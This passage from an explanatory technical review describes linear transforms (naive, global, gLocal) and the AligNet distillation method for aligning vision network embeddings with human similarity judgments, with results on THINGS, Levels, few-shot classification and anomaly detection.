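$$x'=Wx+b$$

The network embeds each image once, and all further training uses the stored vectors. For CLIP ViT-L/14, whose embeddings have 768 entries, $W$ and $b$ together have 590,592 parameters.

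The 2022 study of pretrained networks found that reweighting embeddings in this way is often enough to bring out the similarities people notice. But the same matrix also affects every distinction the human judgments don't cover, and a careless fit can erase them.

### Early versions

In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) gave each coordinate of the embedding its own weight. The predicted similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_k w_k x_{ik}x_{jk}$, the dot product with a diagonal matrix of weights in the middle. They fitted the weights by linear regression from the products of coordinates to human ratings, with a penalty on large weights. The ratings covered six sets of 120 images: animals, cars, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. People rated every pair within a set ten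 times on a scale from 0 to 10.

With VGG embeddings, the weights raised the share of variance explained from 58% to 84% for animals and from 19% to 67% for furniture. These figures are for held-out pairs, whose images could also appear in training pairs. When no image appeared in both training and held-out pairs, the figures were 74% for animals and 35% for furniture.

Weights fitted to one set worked badly on others. Those fitted to fruits explained only 14% of the variance for animals, far less than the unweighted embeddings did. Weights trained on five sets explained 53% to 63% of the variance in the sixth. This was a large improvement for furniture but slightly worse than the unweighted embeddings for animals. Peterson and his co-authors also grouped new images into clusters and had 2,880 people learn the clusters by trial and error. People learned clusters based on the weighted VGG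 similarities more easily than clusters based on the unweighted ones.

In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) objected that the axes of an embedding are arbitrary. Rotating all the embeddings and adjusting the final layer to match leaves the classifier's behaviour unchanged, so there is little reason to expect single coordinates to correspond to anything people pay attention to. A full matrix can stretch the space in any direction.

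They tested this on 112,784 comparisons of 208 bird photographs, in which people chose which of two references was more like a query image. The original VGG embeddings predicted 67.8% of held-out choices, Peterson's method 78.0%, and the best full matrix 90.3%. That matrix treats the query and the reference differently, so the similarity of X to Y need not equal that of Y to X. Earlier research found the same asymmetry in human judgments, but a single set of transformed embeddings cannot reproduce it. Accuracy was lower on photographs not used in training than on new comparisons of photographs that were.

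### The naive transform

In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether a matrix fitted to THINGS also makes embeddings more useful for other tasks. They call their baseline the naive transform. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{global}}+\lambda\|W\|_F^2$$

The 2022 study used nearly the same transformation. The first term of the training loss is the softmax loss on the human answers. It is "global" because random THINGS triplets mostly contain objects from different broad categories. The second term, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared entries of $W$, limits overfitting.

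The THINGS answers cover only one photograph per concept, so they include no comparison between two photographs of cats. A direction in the embedding space that separates one cat from another has little effect on the first term, but any weight on it adds to the second term. Training therefore shrinks that direction towards zero, along with any others that the triplets rarely test. Collecting millions of answers doesn't solve this, because they are all about the same 1,854 photographs.

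### Pulling the matrix towards the identity

The global transform keeps the first term and changes the penalty:

$$L_{\text{global}}+\lambda\min_c\|W-cI\|_F^2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every embedding unchanged. Multiplying all embeddings by the same number $c$ changes no cosine, so the penalty does not constrain the scale learned in training. The best $c$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$, because the off-diagonal entries don't involve $c$ and the mean of a set of numbers minimizes the sum of squared differences from them.

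An invented embedding with two coordinates shows the difference. The first coordinate separates animals from tools, and the second separates one cat from another. Two photographs of tabbies are at (1, 0.3) and (1, 0.4), and a Siamese is at (1, −0.3). Suppose fitting the human answers requires doubling the first coordinate, and the answers contain no information about the second. The table gives the cosine between the first tabby and each of the other two cats.

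| Multipliers | Naive penalty | Global penalty | Cosine, other tabby | Cosine, Siamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 4 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 and 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.956 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.996 | 0.835 |

The naive penalty is lowest for the first row, where all cats become identical, and the global penalty is lowest for the last row, where every cosine keeps its original value. A very strong naive penalty shrinks the whole matrix to zero, while a very strong global penalty restores the original geometry. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) adopted the global penalty because a strong naive penalty can make the transformed embeddings worse than the original ones at predicting human choices.

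### The gLocal transform

In preliminary experiments, Muttenthaler and his co-workers found that fitting the human answers as closely as possible slightly hurt other tasks, while a large $\lambda$ left the embeddings almost unchanged. They therefore added a term that directly protects the neighbours of each image, using photographs from ImageNet. For image $i$, a softmax turns its cosines with all the other images into a probability distribution:

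$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\cos(y_i,y_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\cos(y_i,y_k)/\tau)}$$

The distribution $p$ comes from the original embeddings $y$. The same formula applied to the transformed embeddings gives $q$. The local loss is the cross-entropy between them, averaged over all $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of images:

$$L_{\text{local}}=-\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log q_{ij}$$

This loss is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. At a temperature of 0.1, an image whose cosine similarity is 0.3 higher than another's gets about twenty times the probability, so the loss depends mostly on the closest images. The loss needs neither class labels nor human answers, so it can use over a million photographs from ImageNet, whereas the similarity judgments cover fewer than two thousand.

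The gLocal transform minimizes all three terms together:

$$(1-\alpha)L_{\text{global}}+\alpha L_{\text{local}}+\lambda\min_c\|W-cI\|_F^2$$

The weight $\alpha$ balances agreement with people against preserving the original neighbours. Muttenthaler and his co-workers searched over $\alpha$, $\lambda$, the temperature and the learning rate, and kept the settings that best fitted held-out human odd-one-out answers. The THINGS scores may therefore be slightly optimistic, but no other task influenced the selection. For two CLIP networks from OpenAI, the selected values were $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The linear-transform experiments, including the search, took about 400 hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor.

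### What moves and what stays

To measure the damage to local structure, they found the nearest neighbour of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in CLIP ViT-L/14 and checked whether it was still the nearest after the transform. The naive transform kept the same nearest neighbour for 12.2% of images, the global transform for 73.7%, and gLocal for 76.3%. The new penalty therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the local loss adds 2.6 percentage points.

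All three transforms changed broad structure in much the same way. Muttenthaler and colleagues split each representation into the ten principal components with the largest variance and the remaining 758. The global and gLocal versions were more similar to the naive version than to the original in the top ten components, but more similar to the original in the rest.

Two pairs of THINGS objects show the effect. The values are cosine distances, 1 minus the cosine, in CLIP ViT-L/14.

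| Pair | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| curry, scrambled egg | 0.303 | 0.005 | 0.401 |
| cat, traffic light | 0.285 | 1.379 | 0.982 |

In the original embeddings, the cat is slightly closer to the traffic light than the curry is to the scrambled egg. Both transforms correct the order. The naive transform does so partly by making the two foods almost indistinguishable, while gLocal moves both pairs apart but separates the cat and the traffic light much more. Across broad categories, the distance changes under the two transforms correlate at 0.96. Under the naive transform, food and drink are one of the few pairs of categories that move closer together, and animals move away from plants less than from any other category.

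In the original and gLocal spaces, an image's neighbours often share its pose, its colours or the number of objects in it. The naive transform seems to discard these properties and keep only the kind of thing the image shows.

### Agreement with people and few-shot accuracy

The next table compares three CLIP networks. Two come from OpenAI, and the third was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. "Few-shot" is the average accuracy on six classification datasets, with a logistic regression trained on five labelled images per class. "Anomaly" is the average score on the anomaly-detection tests described below.

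| Network | Transform | THINGS | Few-shot | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, OpenAI | original | 52.78% | 53.05% | 89.65% |
| | naive | 59.92% | 41.20% | 90.75% |
| | gLocal | 59.89% | 55.01% | 91.52% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | original | 46.71% | 67.71% | 90.16% |
| | naive | 60.13% | 47.62% | 92.79% |
| | gLocal | 60.05% | 69.91% | 95.19% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | original | 47.50% | 71.10% | 94.79% |
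| | naive | 60.47% | 50.71% | 93.09% |
| | gLocal | 60.38% | 72.27% | 96.65% |

For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the naive transform gains 13 points on THINGS but loses 20 points of few-shot accuracy. gLocal scores less than a tenth of a point below the naive transform on THINGS, and it raises few-shot accuracy by two points. Agreement with people therefore conflicts with few-shot accuracy much less than the naive transform's results suggest.

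As in the 2022 study, the improved agreement extends to other judgments. gLocal raised the rank correlation between this network and people from 0.355 to 0.637 on one multi-arrangement dataset, from 0.363 to 0.732 on another, and from 0.260 to 0.688 on the pairwise ratings from Peterson's experiments. The naive transform reached almost the same values.

A linear transform $W$ affects the accuracy of a logistic regression mainly when training data are scarce. With plenty of data, the regression would roughly undo any invertible $W$ by adjusting its own weights, since it is also linear. With five images per class, many different classifiers fit the training data equally well, and the regression's penalty on large weights favours those that use the directions with the most spread. Enlarging the directions that separate broad categories therefore makes them easier to use, and shrinking a direction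 almost to zero makes it nearly unusable. This fits the finding that gLocal's benefits were largest when training images were scarce.

In the table, the three networks also end up within half a point of each other on THINGS, after starting six points apart. Scores after a transform are a poor guide to how human-like a network was beforehand. To test this, Avitan and Golan fitted a full matrix to the THINGS answers for each of 20 networks. They then generated artificial answers from one fitted network at a time, with realistic noise, and fitted a new matrix for each of the 20 networks to those answers. The network that had produced the answers should predict them best. It did so less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million training triplets, and less than half the time with 100,000, compared with 5% for guessing. Using a diagonal matrix, or no fitting at all, made the right network easier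 to identify but predicted people's answers less well. This matters little to an engineer who only wants a better embedding, but it should worry a cognitive scientist comparing networks as models of people more.

### Which datasets gain

The few-shot averages combine datasets with very different results. Entity-13 and Entity-30 are BREEDS benchmarks with 13 and 30 broad classes, whose training and test images show different subclasses. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and CIFAR-100 coarse groups them into 20 broad categories. SUN397 contains scenes, and DTD contains textures. The table gives the change in five-shot accuracy, in percentage points, from the original embeddings to gLocal. The first three networks are versions of CLIP ViT-L/14, and the last is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels.

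| Dataset | OpenAI | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | +6.6 | +3.7 | +5.3 | +9.9 |
| Entity-30 | +3.1 | +3.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 coarse | +1.5 | +0.7 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −3.2 |
| SUN397 | +1.3 | +0.8 | +1.0 | −2.9 |
| DTD | +0.4 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −2.5 |

The gains are largest where a classifier has to recognize a broad category from a few examples. A classifier that has seen five examples does better if other members of the category lie near them, and the THINGS answers reflect this kind of structure. On CIFAR-100 and DTD, whose classes are narrow, the two LAION networks lose up to about a point. Small losses on fine distinctions are unsurprising, since gLocal still changes the nearest neighbour of roughly a quarter of images.

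The pattern is less clear when gLocal is combined with Tip-Adapter, a method for few-shot learning with CLIP that compares an image with class names and stored examples. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, accuracy rose on all six datasets, including by nearly 19 points on CIFAR-100. For the LAION-400M network, it fell on all six, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. The gain on CIFAR-100 was large partly because the starting accuracy was low. With settings tuned for ImageNet, Tip-Adapter scored 45.8% there before the transform, compared with 72.2% for plain logistic regression.

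### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector is given training images of only one class, such as airplanes, and has to detect when a new image shows something else. Muttenthaler and his co-workers scored each new image by its average cosine distance to the five nearest training images. They report the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image, which is 50% for guessing. Unlike logistic regression, this method can't reweight the embedding, so it depends directly on the distances.

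In the harder tests (the second group in the table), the normal test images come from different subclasses than the normal training images. In CIFAR-100 shift, for example, three subclasses of each broad category are used for training and the other two for testing. Each cell gives the score before and after gLocal.

| Dataset | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
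|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1 → 98.2 | 99.0 → 99.1 | 94.7 → 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.4 → 97.2 | 98.8 → 99.0 | 96.5 → 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100 coarse | 88.5 → 95.8 | 98.1 → 98.5 | 94.3 → 91.2 |
| DTD | 92.0 → 94.9 | 94.9 → 96.8 | 94.5 → 91.5 |
| *With shift:* | | | |
| Entity-13 | 88.5 → 93.2 | 90.3 → 93.1 | 89.6 → 87.2 |
| Entity-30 | 91.3 → 95.5 | 92.1 → 95.5 | 93.5 → 89.6 |
| Living-17 | 97.3 → 97.7 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 98.3 → 89.9 |
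| Nonliving-26 | 84.7 → 92.5 | 88.8 → 93.5 | 90.6 → 88.7 |
| CIFAR-100 shift | 73.7 → 87.1 | 89.7 → 93.9 | 84.7 → 84.5 |

The OpenAI network improves on every test, by more than 13 points on CIFAR-100 shift. The LAION-2B network already scored near 99% on some standard tests and improves mainly under shift. It scores 98.5% on CIFAR-100 coarse, above the best earlier result of 97.3%, but its original embeddings also beat that result.

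The naive transform also improves average anomaly detection for both OpenAI networks, though less than gLocal does. Most anomalies in these tests come from quite different categories, so losing fine distinctions probably matters less here than in few-shot classification.

The local loss adds little on these tasks too. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the global transform, which needs no ImageNet images, averaged 69.92% on few-shot classification and 95.49% on anomaly detection, compared with 69.91% and 95.19% for gLocal. For the LAION networks, gLocal scored higher, by at most 0.6 points. Someone with limited resources could reasonably use only the global transform.

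### Does the human structure explain the gains?

Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the gains to the way people organize broad categories. The gains could have other causes, because gLocal also changes the scale and centre of the embeddings and uses unlabelled ImageNet photographs. The researchers first set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the human answers and keeps everything else, and found no improvement on other tasks.

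They then trained gLocal on wrong answers, replacing the human choice of odd one out in each triplet with one of the other two items, picked at random, and keeping the same settings. For all the CLIP networks, the resulting transform did slightly worse than the original embeddings on few-shot learning and anomaly detection, and much worse than gLocal trained on the human choices. Training on arbitrary triplet answers is therefore not enough to improve on the original embeddings.

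The control is less decisive than it looks because replacing the odd one out in this way always pairs the human odd item with one of the two items people kept together, so the wrong answers systematically oppose the human ones. It is not very surprising that such answers fail to help. A stricter test would compare human answers with other sensible sources of broad structure, such as category labels. This comparison is more pressing now that *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained with very coarse labels agreed better with the THINGS judgments than all the other networks it compared. If coarse labels can produce much of the same geometry, the gains might come from broad categories rather than from anything specific to human similarity judgments.

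*Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) trained a model to learn new tasks from examples in its input. The model first applies a fixed linear transform to a frozen network's embeddings, and the transformed embeddings predicted human choices on THINGS and *Levels* better. Training for quick learning thus moved the geometry towards people's. Since training on human answers had also improved few-shot learning, this result makes a real connection between few-shot learning and human-like geometry more plausible.

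The results for ImageNet-trained networks are harder to explain. gLocal improved ResNet-50's few-shot accuracy on Entity-13 and Entity-30, although these benchmarks consist of ImageNet classes the network had already learned. It made ResNet-50 worse on the other four few-shot datasets and on all the anomaly tests in the table. AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier, lost over seven points on SUN397. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that the transform works only if the embeddings already contain the concepts people use to organize objects, and that ImageNet training may not provide them.

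This is plausible, since the 2022 study found concepts such as sport much harder to recover from ImageNet networks than from image-text ones. There may also have been less to repair, since ResNet-50 beat OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on three of the four standard anomaly tests in the table before any transform, even though it is a much weaker network overall. But that would explain small gains, not a drop of eight points on Living-17. If the missing concepts are the cause, the network itself has to change, because reweighting a frozen embedding can't supply them. In their later work on AligNet, Muttenthaler and colleagues use a linear transform only to make a teacher, then retrain whole networks to match it.

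### Concept convexity

The few-shot results suggest that a good embedding keeps the members of a category together. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) measured a related property, convexity, in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*. The idea comes from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed that human concepts are convex regions of a mental space, meaning that if two points belong to a concept, everything between them does too.

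Straight lines may be misleading in a curved embedding space, so the measure uses paths between neighbouring images instead:

1. Connect each image to its ten nearest neighbours.
2. For every two images of the same category, find the shortest path between them along these connections.
3. Compute the share of images on the path that belong to the category, and average over all pairs.

Dorszewski and her co-authors applied this to 27 broad THINGS categories, with 100 images each, in six vision transformers. They tested each network as pretrained and after fine-tuning to classify ImageNet, then fitted the naive transform to the last layer.

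| Networks | Change in odd-one-out accuracy | Change in convexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | +13.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Fine-tuned | +14.1 points | −2.5 points |

Convexity rose in five of the six pretrained networks and fell in four of the six fine-tuned ones. The averages are small compared with the differences between networks, so they are only weak evidence of a general rule. The contrast is still plausible, because fine-tuning had already raised convexity by an average of 27 points without consistently changing agreement with people. Fine-tuned networks therefore have more convexity to lose when a transform rearranges neighbours.

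In the first half of the networks, layers with higher odd-one-out accuracy also had more convex categories, with a correlation of 0.91. In the second half, the correlation was 0.4 for pretrained networks and −0.54 for fine-tuned ones. This suggests that convex categories and human-like distances between them are partly separate properties in a classifier's later layers, and that improving one can reduce the other. Dorszewski and colleagues tested only the naive transform, so the loss of convexity in fine-tuned networks may be another case of the damage that the global and gLocal penalties are meant to prevent.

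## Generating millions of triplets from a human-aligned teacher

A linear transform can't add concepts that a network lacks. Fine-tuning all the weights on the THINGS answers changes the network itself, but a whole network is flexible enough to overfit 1,854 images. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this approach on two networks, the self-supervised DINOv1 and the image-text network SigLIP ViT-B, with many learning rates and weight penalties. In almost every case, the tuned network did worse than the original at one-shot ImageNet classification, where a classifier gets one labelled example per class. It also agreed less with the THINGS answers than networks that had never trained on THINGS images.

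Those better networks came from AligNet, a method that Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025. AligNet uses the human answers only to adjust a teacher network. The teacher then labels ten million new triplets, and other networks, the students, learn from its labels. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a linear map to the teacher's embeddings so that they predict human choices on THINGS.
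2. Embed the ImageNet training photographs with the adjusted teacher and group them into clusters.
3. Make triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
4. Compute the teacher's probability that each pair in a triplet is the most similar one.
5. Fine-tune the students to reproduce these probabilities while staying close to their original weights.

### The teacher

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large image-text network trained much like CLIP. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose it because it led the image-text networks on standard vision benchmarks at the time. Its embeddings have 1,152 entries, so the map $x'=Wx+b$ has about 1.33 million parameters. They fit it by minimizing

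$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^*_s\,\|\,q_s\bigr)+\lambda\,\Bigl\|W-\Bigl(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}W_{jj}\Bigr)I\Bigr\|_F^2$$

Here $p^*_s$ contains the human choice probabilities that VICE estimates for triplet $s$, $q_s$ is the softmax of the three dot products between the transformed embeddings, and $d$ is 1,152. The penalty is the same as in the global transform, with the best multiple of the identity written out as the average diagonal entry, so the only real change is the soft labels.

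This map raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.70%, against a ceiling of about 67%. Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared this kind of map with gLocal on the networks from their 2023 study. On *Levels*, the map predicted people's choices, disagreements and response times at least as well as gLocal. The map also needs no extra photographs to preserve the original neighbours.

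### Cluster-based sampling

The adjusted teacher embeds all 1,281,167 ImageNet training photographs, and k-means clustering then groups them. K-means places a fixed number of centres among the embeddings, then alternates between assigning each photograph to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its members until the groups stop changing. Muttenthaler and colleagues used 500 clusters, a number they chose with the elbow criterion, which is the point where extra clusters stop making the groups much tighter.

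Clusters are useful because random triplets rarely contain two similar photographs. With 500 clusters of equal size, only 0.6% of random triplets would include two photographs from the same cluster. Cluster-based sampling puts two photographs from the same cluster in every triplet and can take the third from anywhere else. Students trained on random triplets did consistently and substantially worse at one-shot classification. Sampling by ImageNet's own class labels worked as well as sampling by clusters, so the clusters mainly make the method usable on unlabelled photographs.

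In ten million triplets, each ImageNet photograph appears about 23 times on average, compared with about 7,600 times for each photograph in the THINGS answers. ImageNet's greater variety probably does not explain AligNet's success. In another experiment, Muttenthaler and colleagues varied the number of available photographs over three orders of magnitude and the number of triplets over four. More photographs helped only slightly. More triplets helped more, with diminishing returns, and a hundredth of either was enough to keep most of the one-shot gain. The researchers suspect that direct training on THINGS does badly partly because its triplets are random and each label is a single answer.

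### Similarity distillation

Distillation means training a student network to reproduce what a teacher computes. AligNet distills the similarities within each triplet instead of the embeddings themselves, so the teacher's embeddings can have 1,152 entries and the student's 768. For a batch of $B$ triplets, the full objective is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\mathrm{KL}\Bigl(\sigma(S'_s/\tau')\,\Big\|\,\sigma(S^\dagger_s/\tau^\dagger)\Bigr)+\lambda\,\|\theta^*-\theta^\dagger\|_2^2$$

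$S'_s$ contains the teacher's three dot products for triplet $s$, $S^\dagger_s$ contains the student's, and $\sigma$ is the softmax. The teacher's temperature $\tau'$ is 1. The student's temperature $\tau^\dagger$ is 100, which Muttenthaler and colleagues chose after trying a range of values.

Suppose the teacher's dot products for a triplet are 2, 0.5 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. With a temperature of 100, the student matches these probabilities exactly when its first dot product exceeds the second by 150 and the third by 200. A high temperature suits a student with long embeddings, whose dot products are large. At a low temperature, such a student would start with probabilities near 0 and 1 and would have to shrink its embeddings to match the teacher.

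The second term penalizes the squared distance between the student's weights $\theta^\dagger$ and its pretrained weights $\theta^*$. It works like ordinary weight decay, except that it pulls the weights towards their pretrained values instead of zero. The identity penalty plays the same role for a single matrix.

All the students are vision transformers. Three are ImageNet classifiers, ViT-S (22 million parameters), ViT-B (87 million) and ViT-L (305 million). The other four are the size of ViT-B and differ in their original training. CapPa learned to write captions, DINOv1 and DINOv2 learned from images alone, and SigLIP ViT-B learned to match images with text.

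### The *Levels* dataset

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected *Levels* because existing datasets did not separate broad similarities from fine ones. They recruited 508 people online and kept 473, excluding 28 who failed attention checks or let too many trials time out and 7 who did not finish. Each session contained 330 triplets and took about 45 minutes. The instructions allowed people to choose by meaning or by appearance.

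A coarse triplet shows photographs of three different categories, a fine triplet shows three of the same category, and a class-boundary triplet shows two of one category and one of another. ImageNet has many classes for dog breeds and bird species, so the researchers merged its classes into 717 broader ones and sampled evenly from those. Five people answered each triplet.

Both *Levels* and AligNet's training triplets use photographs from ImageNet, so *Levels* tests the students on new human judgments but not on an unfamiliar kind of picture. Its class-boundary triplets are also made up almost the same way as the training triplets, with two related photographs and a third from outside their group.

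### Results by level

Each cell gives odd-one-out accuracy, in percent, before and after AligNet training. For the teacher, the second number is accuracy after the linear map.

| Network | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1 → 67.1 | 51.3 → 58.9 | 92.2 → 93.8 |
| ViT-B | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| ViT-L | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| CapPa | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
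| DINOv1 | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| Teacher | 50.2 → 68.0 | 57.3 → 58.9 | 90.4 → 93.1 |
| *Human agreement* | *61.9* | *65.9* | *89.2* |

Accuracy improved most on coarse triplets, rising from 36.09–57.38% to 65.70–68.56% among the ViT-B-sized students. Human agreement was 61.92%. ViT-L had the lowest initial accuracy and the highest final accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered the same triplets from a written prompt, scored 61.3% on coarse triplets, 61.3% on fine ones and 89.9% at class boundaries.

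The students can beat the human figure on coarse triplets because the human figure compares one person's answer with the majority of the other four, while a network's figure compares its answer with the majority of all five. Suppose 60% of the population would pick one image as the odd one out and 40% would pick another. A network that always gives the more popular answer would match the majority of five people 68% of the time. A randomly chosen person would match the majority of the other four only 53% of the time, counting a tie as half a match. The ceiling for networks is the score of a model that always gives the most popular answer, which must be higher than 61.92%.

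Every student except DINOv1 improved on fine triplets, though none reached the level of human agreement. The gains are a little surprising because THINGS has only one photograph per concept and the clusters are broad. All the students did at least as well as the teacher, even though the teacher was their only source of new information. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the gains come from combining human judgments about broad categories with the teacher's fine structure.

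The effect of the linear map alone varied widely between networks. It raised CapPa to 66.7% on coarse triplets and SigLIP ViT-B to 68.2%, about as high as full AligNet training did. It raised the ViT-B classifier only to 41.0%, compared with 67.7% for AligNet. This fits the earlier conjecture that ImageNet classifiers lack some concepts, which reweighting cannot recover. AligNet can supply the missing concepts from the teacher, which learned them from images and text. Even for CapPa, full training scored about seven points higher on fine triplets and five points higher at class boundaries.

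Agreement also improved on judgments from other tasks. The rank correlation between ViT-B and people rose from 0.056 to 0.748 on one multi-arrangement dataset and from 0.046 to 0.660 on the other. On Peterson's ratings of mixed objects it rose from 0.092 to 0.702. On ratings within single categories, the students improved for animals and cars but showed no clear change for fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and cars.

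After training, the students score almost the same on the first multi-arrangement dataset. Their correlations range from 0.739 to 0.751, compared with 0.041 to 0.492 before training. Because the students all imitate the same teacher, their final scores are a poor guide to the original networks, as are scores after a linear transform.

### Uncertainty and response times

The *Levels* experiment also recorded how long people took to answer. The median was 2.04 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.07 for fine ones and 3.25 for coarse ones. People took longer on triplets where the five answers disagreed more, so slow answers are a rough sign of uncertainty. The correlation between response time and disagreement was 0.33 for coarse triplets, 0.36 for fine ones and 0.44 for class-boundary ones.

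For a network, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured uncertainty as the entropy of its three probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}q\log q$$

Entropy is 0 when one pair has probability 1 and reaches a maximum of 1.10 when all three pairs are equally likely. The probabilities 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 have an entropy of 0.75.

Before AligNet training, the students' entropy was barely correlated with human response times on coarse triplets (rank correlations of −0.01 to 0.18) or fine ones (0.05 to 0.16), and more strongly correlated at class boundaries (0.21 to 0.43). After training, the correlations were higher at every level. The *Nature* article reports 0.48 to 0.51 for coarse triplets, but the text of its supplement describes these values as close to 0.4 and the class-boundary values as close to 0.5. The exact correlation for coarse triplets is therefore unclear, though both figures are far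 above the original range.

This is some of the better evidence for soft labels, because no response times were used in training. The students' uncertainty may even correlate with response times more strongly than human disagreement does. That would be plausible because human disagreement is a coarse measure. Five votes over three options can produce only five entropy values, whereas a network's probabilities vary continuously.

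Response times also depend on things other than similarity, such as how quickly someone recognizes an object, so even a perfect model of similarity judgments would not correlate perfectly with response times.

### One-shot classification

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether the new geometry helps on other tasks by using one-shot linear probes on ten image datasets, including bird species, flowers, textures, scenes and land use seen from above. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Some gains were large, such as a 2.7-fold rise in DINOv2's accuracy on a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

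The gains persisted with more examples and were larger for larger students. With ten examples per class, average accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L. DINOv1 and the ViT-B classifier had already been trained on ImageNet but still improved at one-shot ImageNet classification, so exposure to those photographs can't fully explain the gains.

### Shifted and difficult images

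Every student improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks, which test a probe on unfamiliar subclasses, and the weakest networks improved the most. Fine-tuning the teacher on its own triplets also improved it slightly.

These gains warrant some caution because BREEDS is built from ImageNet classes, and AligNet draws its triplets from the entire ImageNet training set. The probe was not trained on the test subclasses, but the student was trained on photographs of them during AligNet training, along with the teacher's similarity judgments. The distribution shift is therefore much weaker for the student than for the probe.

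Muttenthaler and colleagues found further support for this conclusion by training a ViT-B from random weights on AligNet triplets alone. The model matched the pretrained students on Entity-13 and Entity-30, scored slightly lower on the other two BREEDS benchmarks, and did almost as well on THINGS. However, its one-shot ImageNet accuracy was only about 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP ViT-B. The model seems to learn broad categories very well from the triplets, but finer distinctions still depend on pretraining.

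All the students in the main comparison became more accurate on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. The gains were as large as 9.5 percentage points, and CapPa's accuracy rose to 1.6 times its original value. Across all the networks in the supplement, the average gain was 5.6 points.

Results on other ImageNet variants were weaker. Average accuracy rose by 1.8 points on ImageNet-C, which contains noisy and blurred images, and by 1.4 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The SigLIP networks became slightly worse on both. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, gained almost nothing on these variants and sometimes lost accuracy. SigLIP and SigLIP2 are both strong image-text networks, so they may have less to learn from a SigLIP teacher.

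Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the gains in robustness as comparable to those of adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images. The ViT-B classifier with AligNet did better on ImageNet-A than an adversarially trained ViT-B in a survey by Liu and colleagues (15.2% against 8.8%) but worse on ImageNet-R (40.2% against 50.7%). In the same survey, a CLIP network of that size reached 50% on ImageNet-A and 77.7% on ImageNet-R, so the choice of pretraining matters far more than either method.

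The students' judgments of small image patches changed very little. On BAPPS, a dataset in which people compare distorted patches, most students improved slightly, though DINOv1 became significantly worse at judging one group of distortions. This test used only the first five layers of each network, the ones AligNet changes least.

### The unaligned-teacher ablation

AligNet trains a student on cluster-based triplets from a larger teacher that has been adjusted using human judgments. To isolate the effect of those judgments, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure without the linear map that adjusts the teacher. This version, UnaligNet, keeps the SigLIP teacher, the clustering and the loss.

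The table gives accuracy on *Levels*, in percent, for the original students and for those trained with each teacher.

| Student | Coarse, original | Coarse, unaligned | Coarse, aligned | Boundary, original | Boundary, unaligned | Boundary, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 88.7 | 91.7 | 94.0 |
| ViT-L | 35.5 | 57.8 | 68.6 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| CapPa | 43.0 | 53.6 | 66.1 | 70.4 | 90.9 | 93.1 |
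| DINOv1 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 65.7 | 90.1 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 93.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 | 82.0 | 90.8 | 93.8 |

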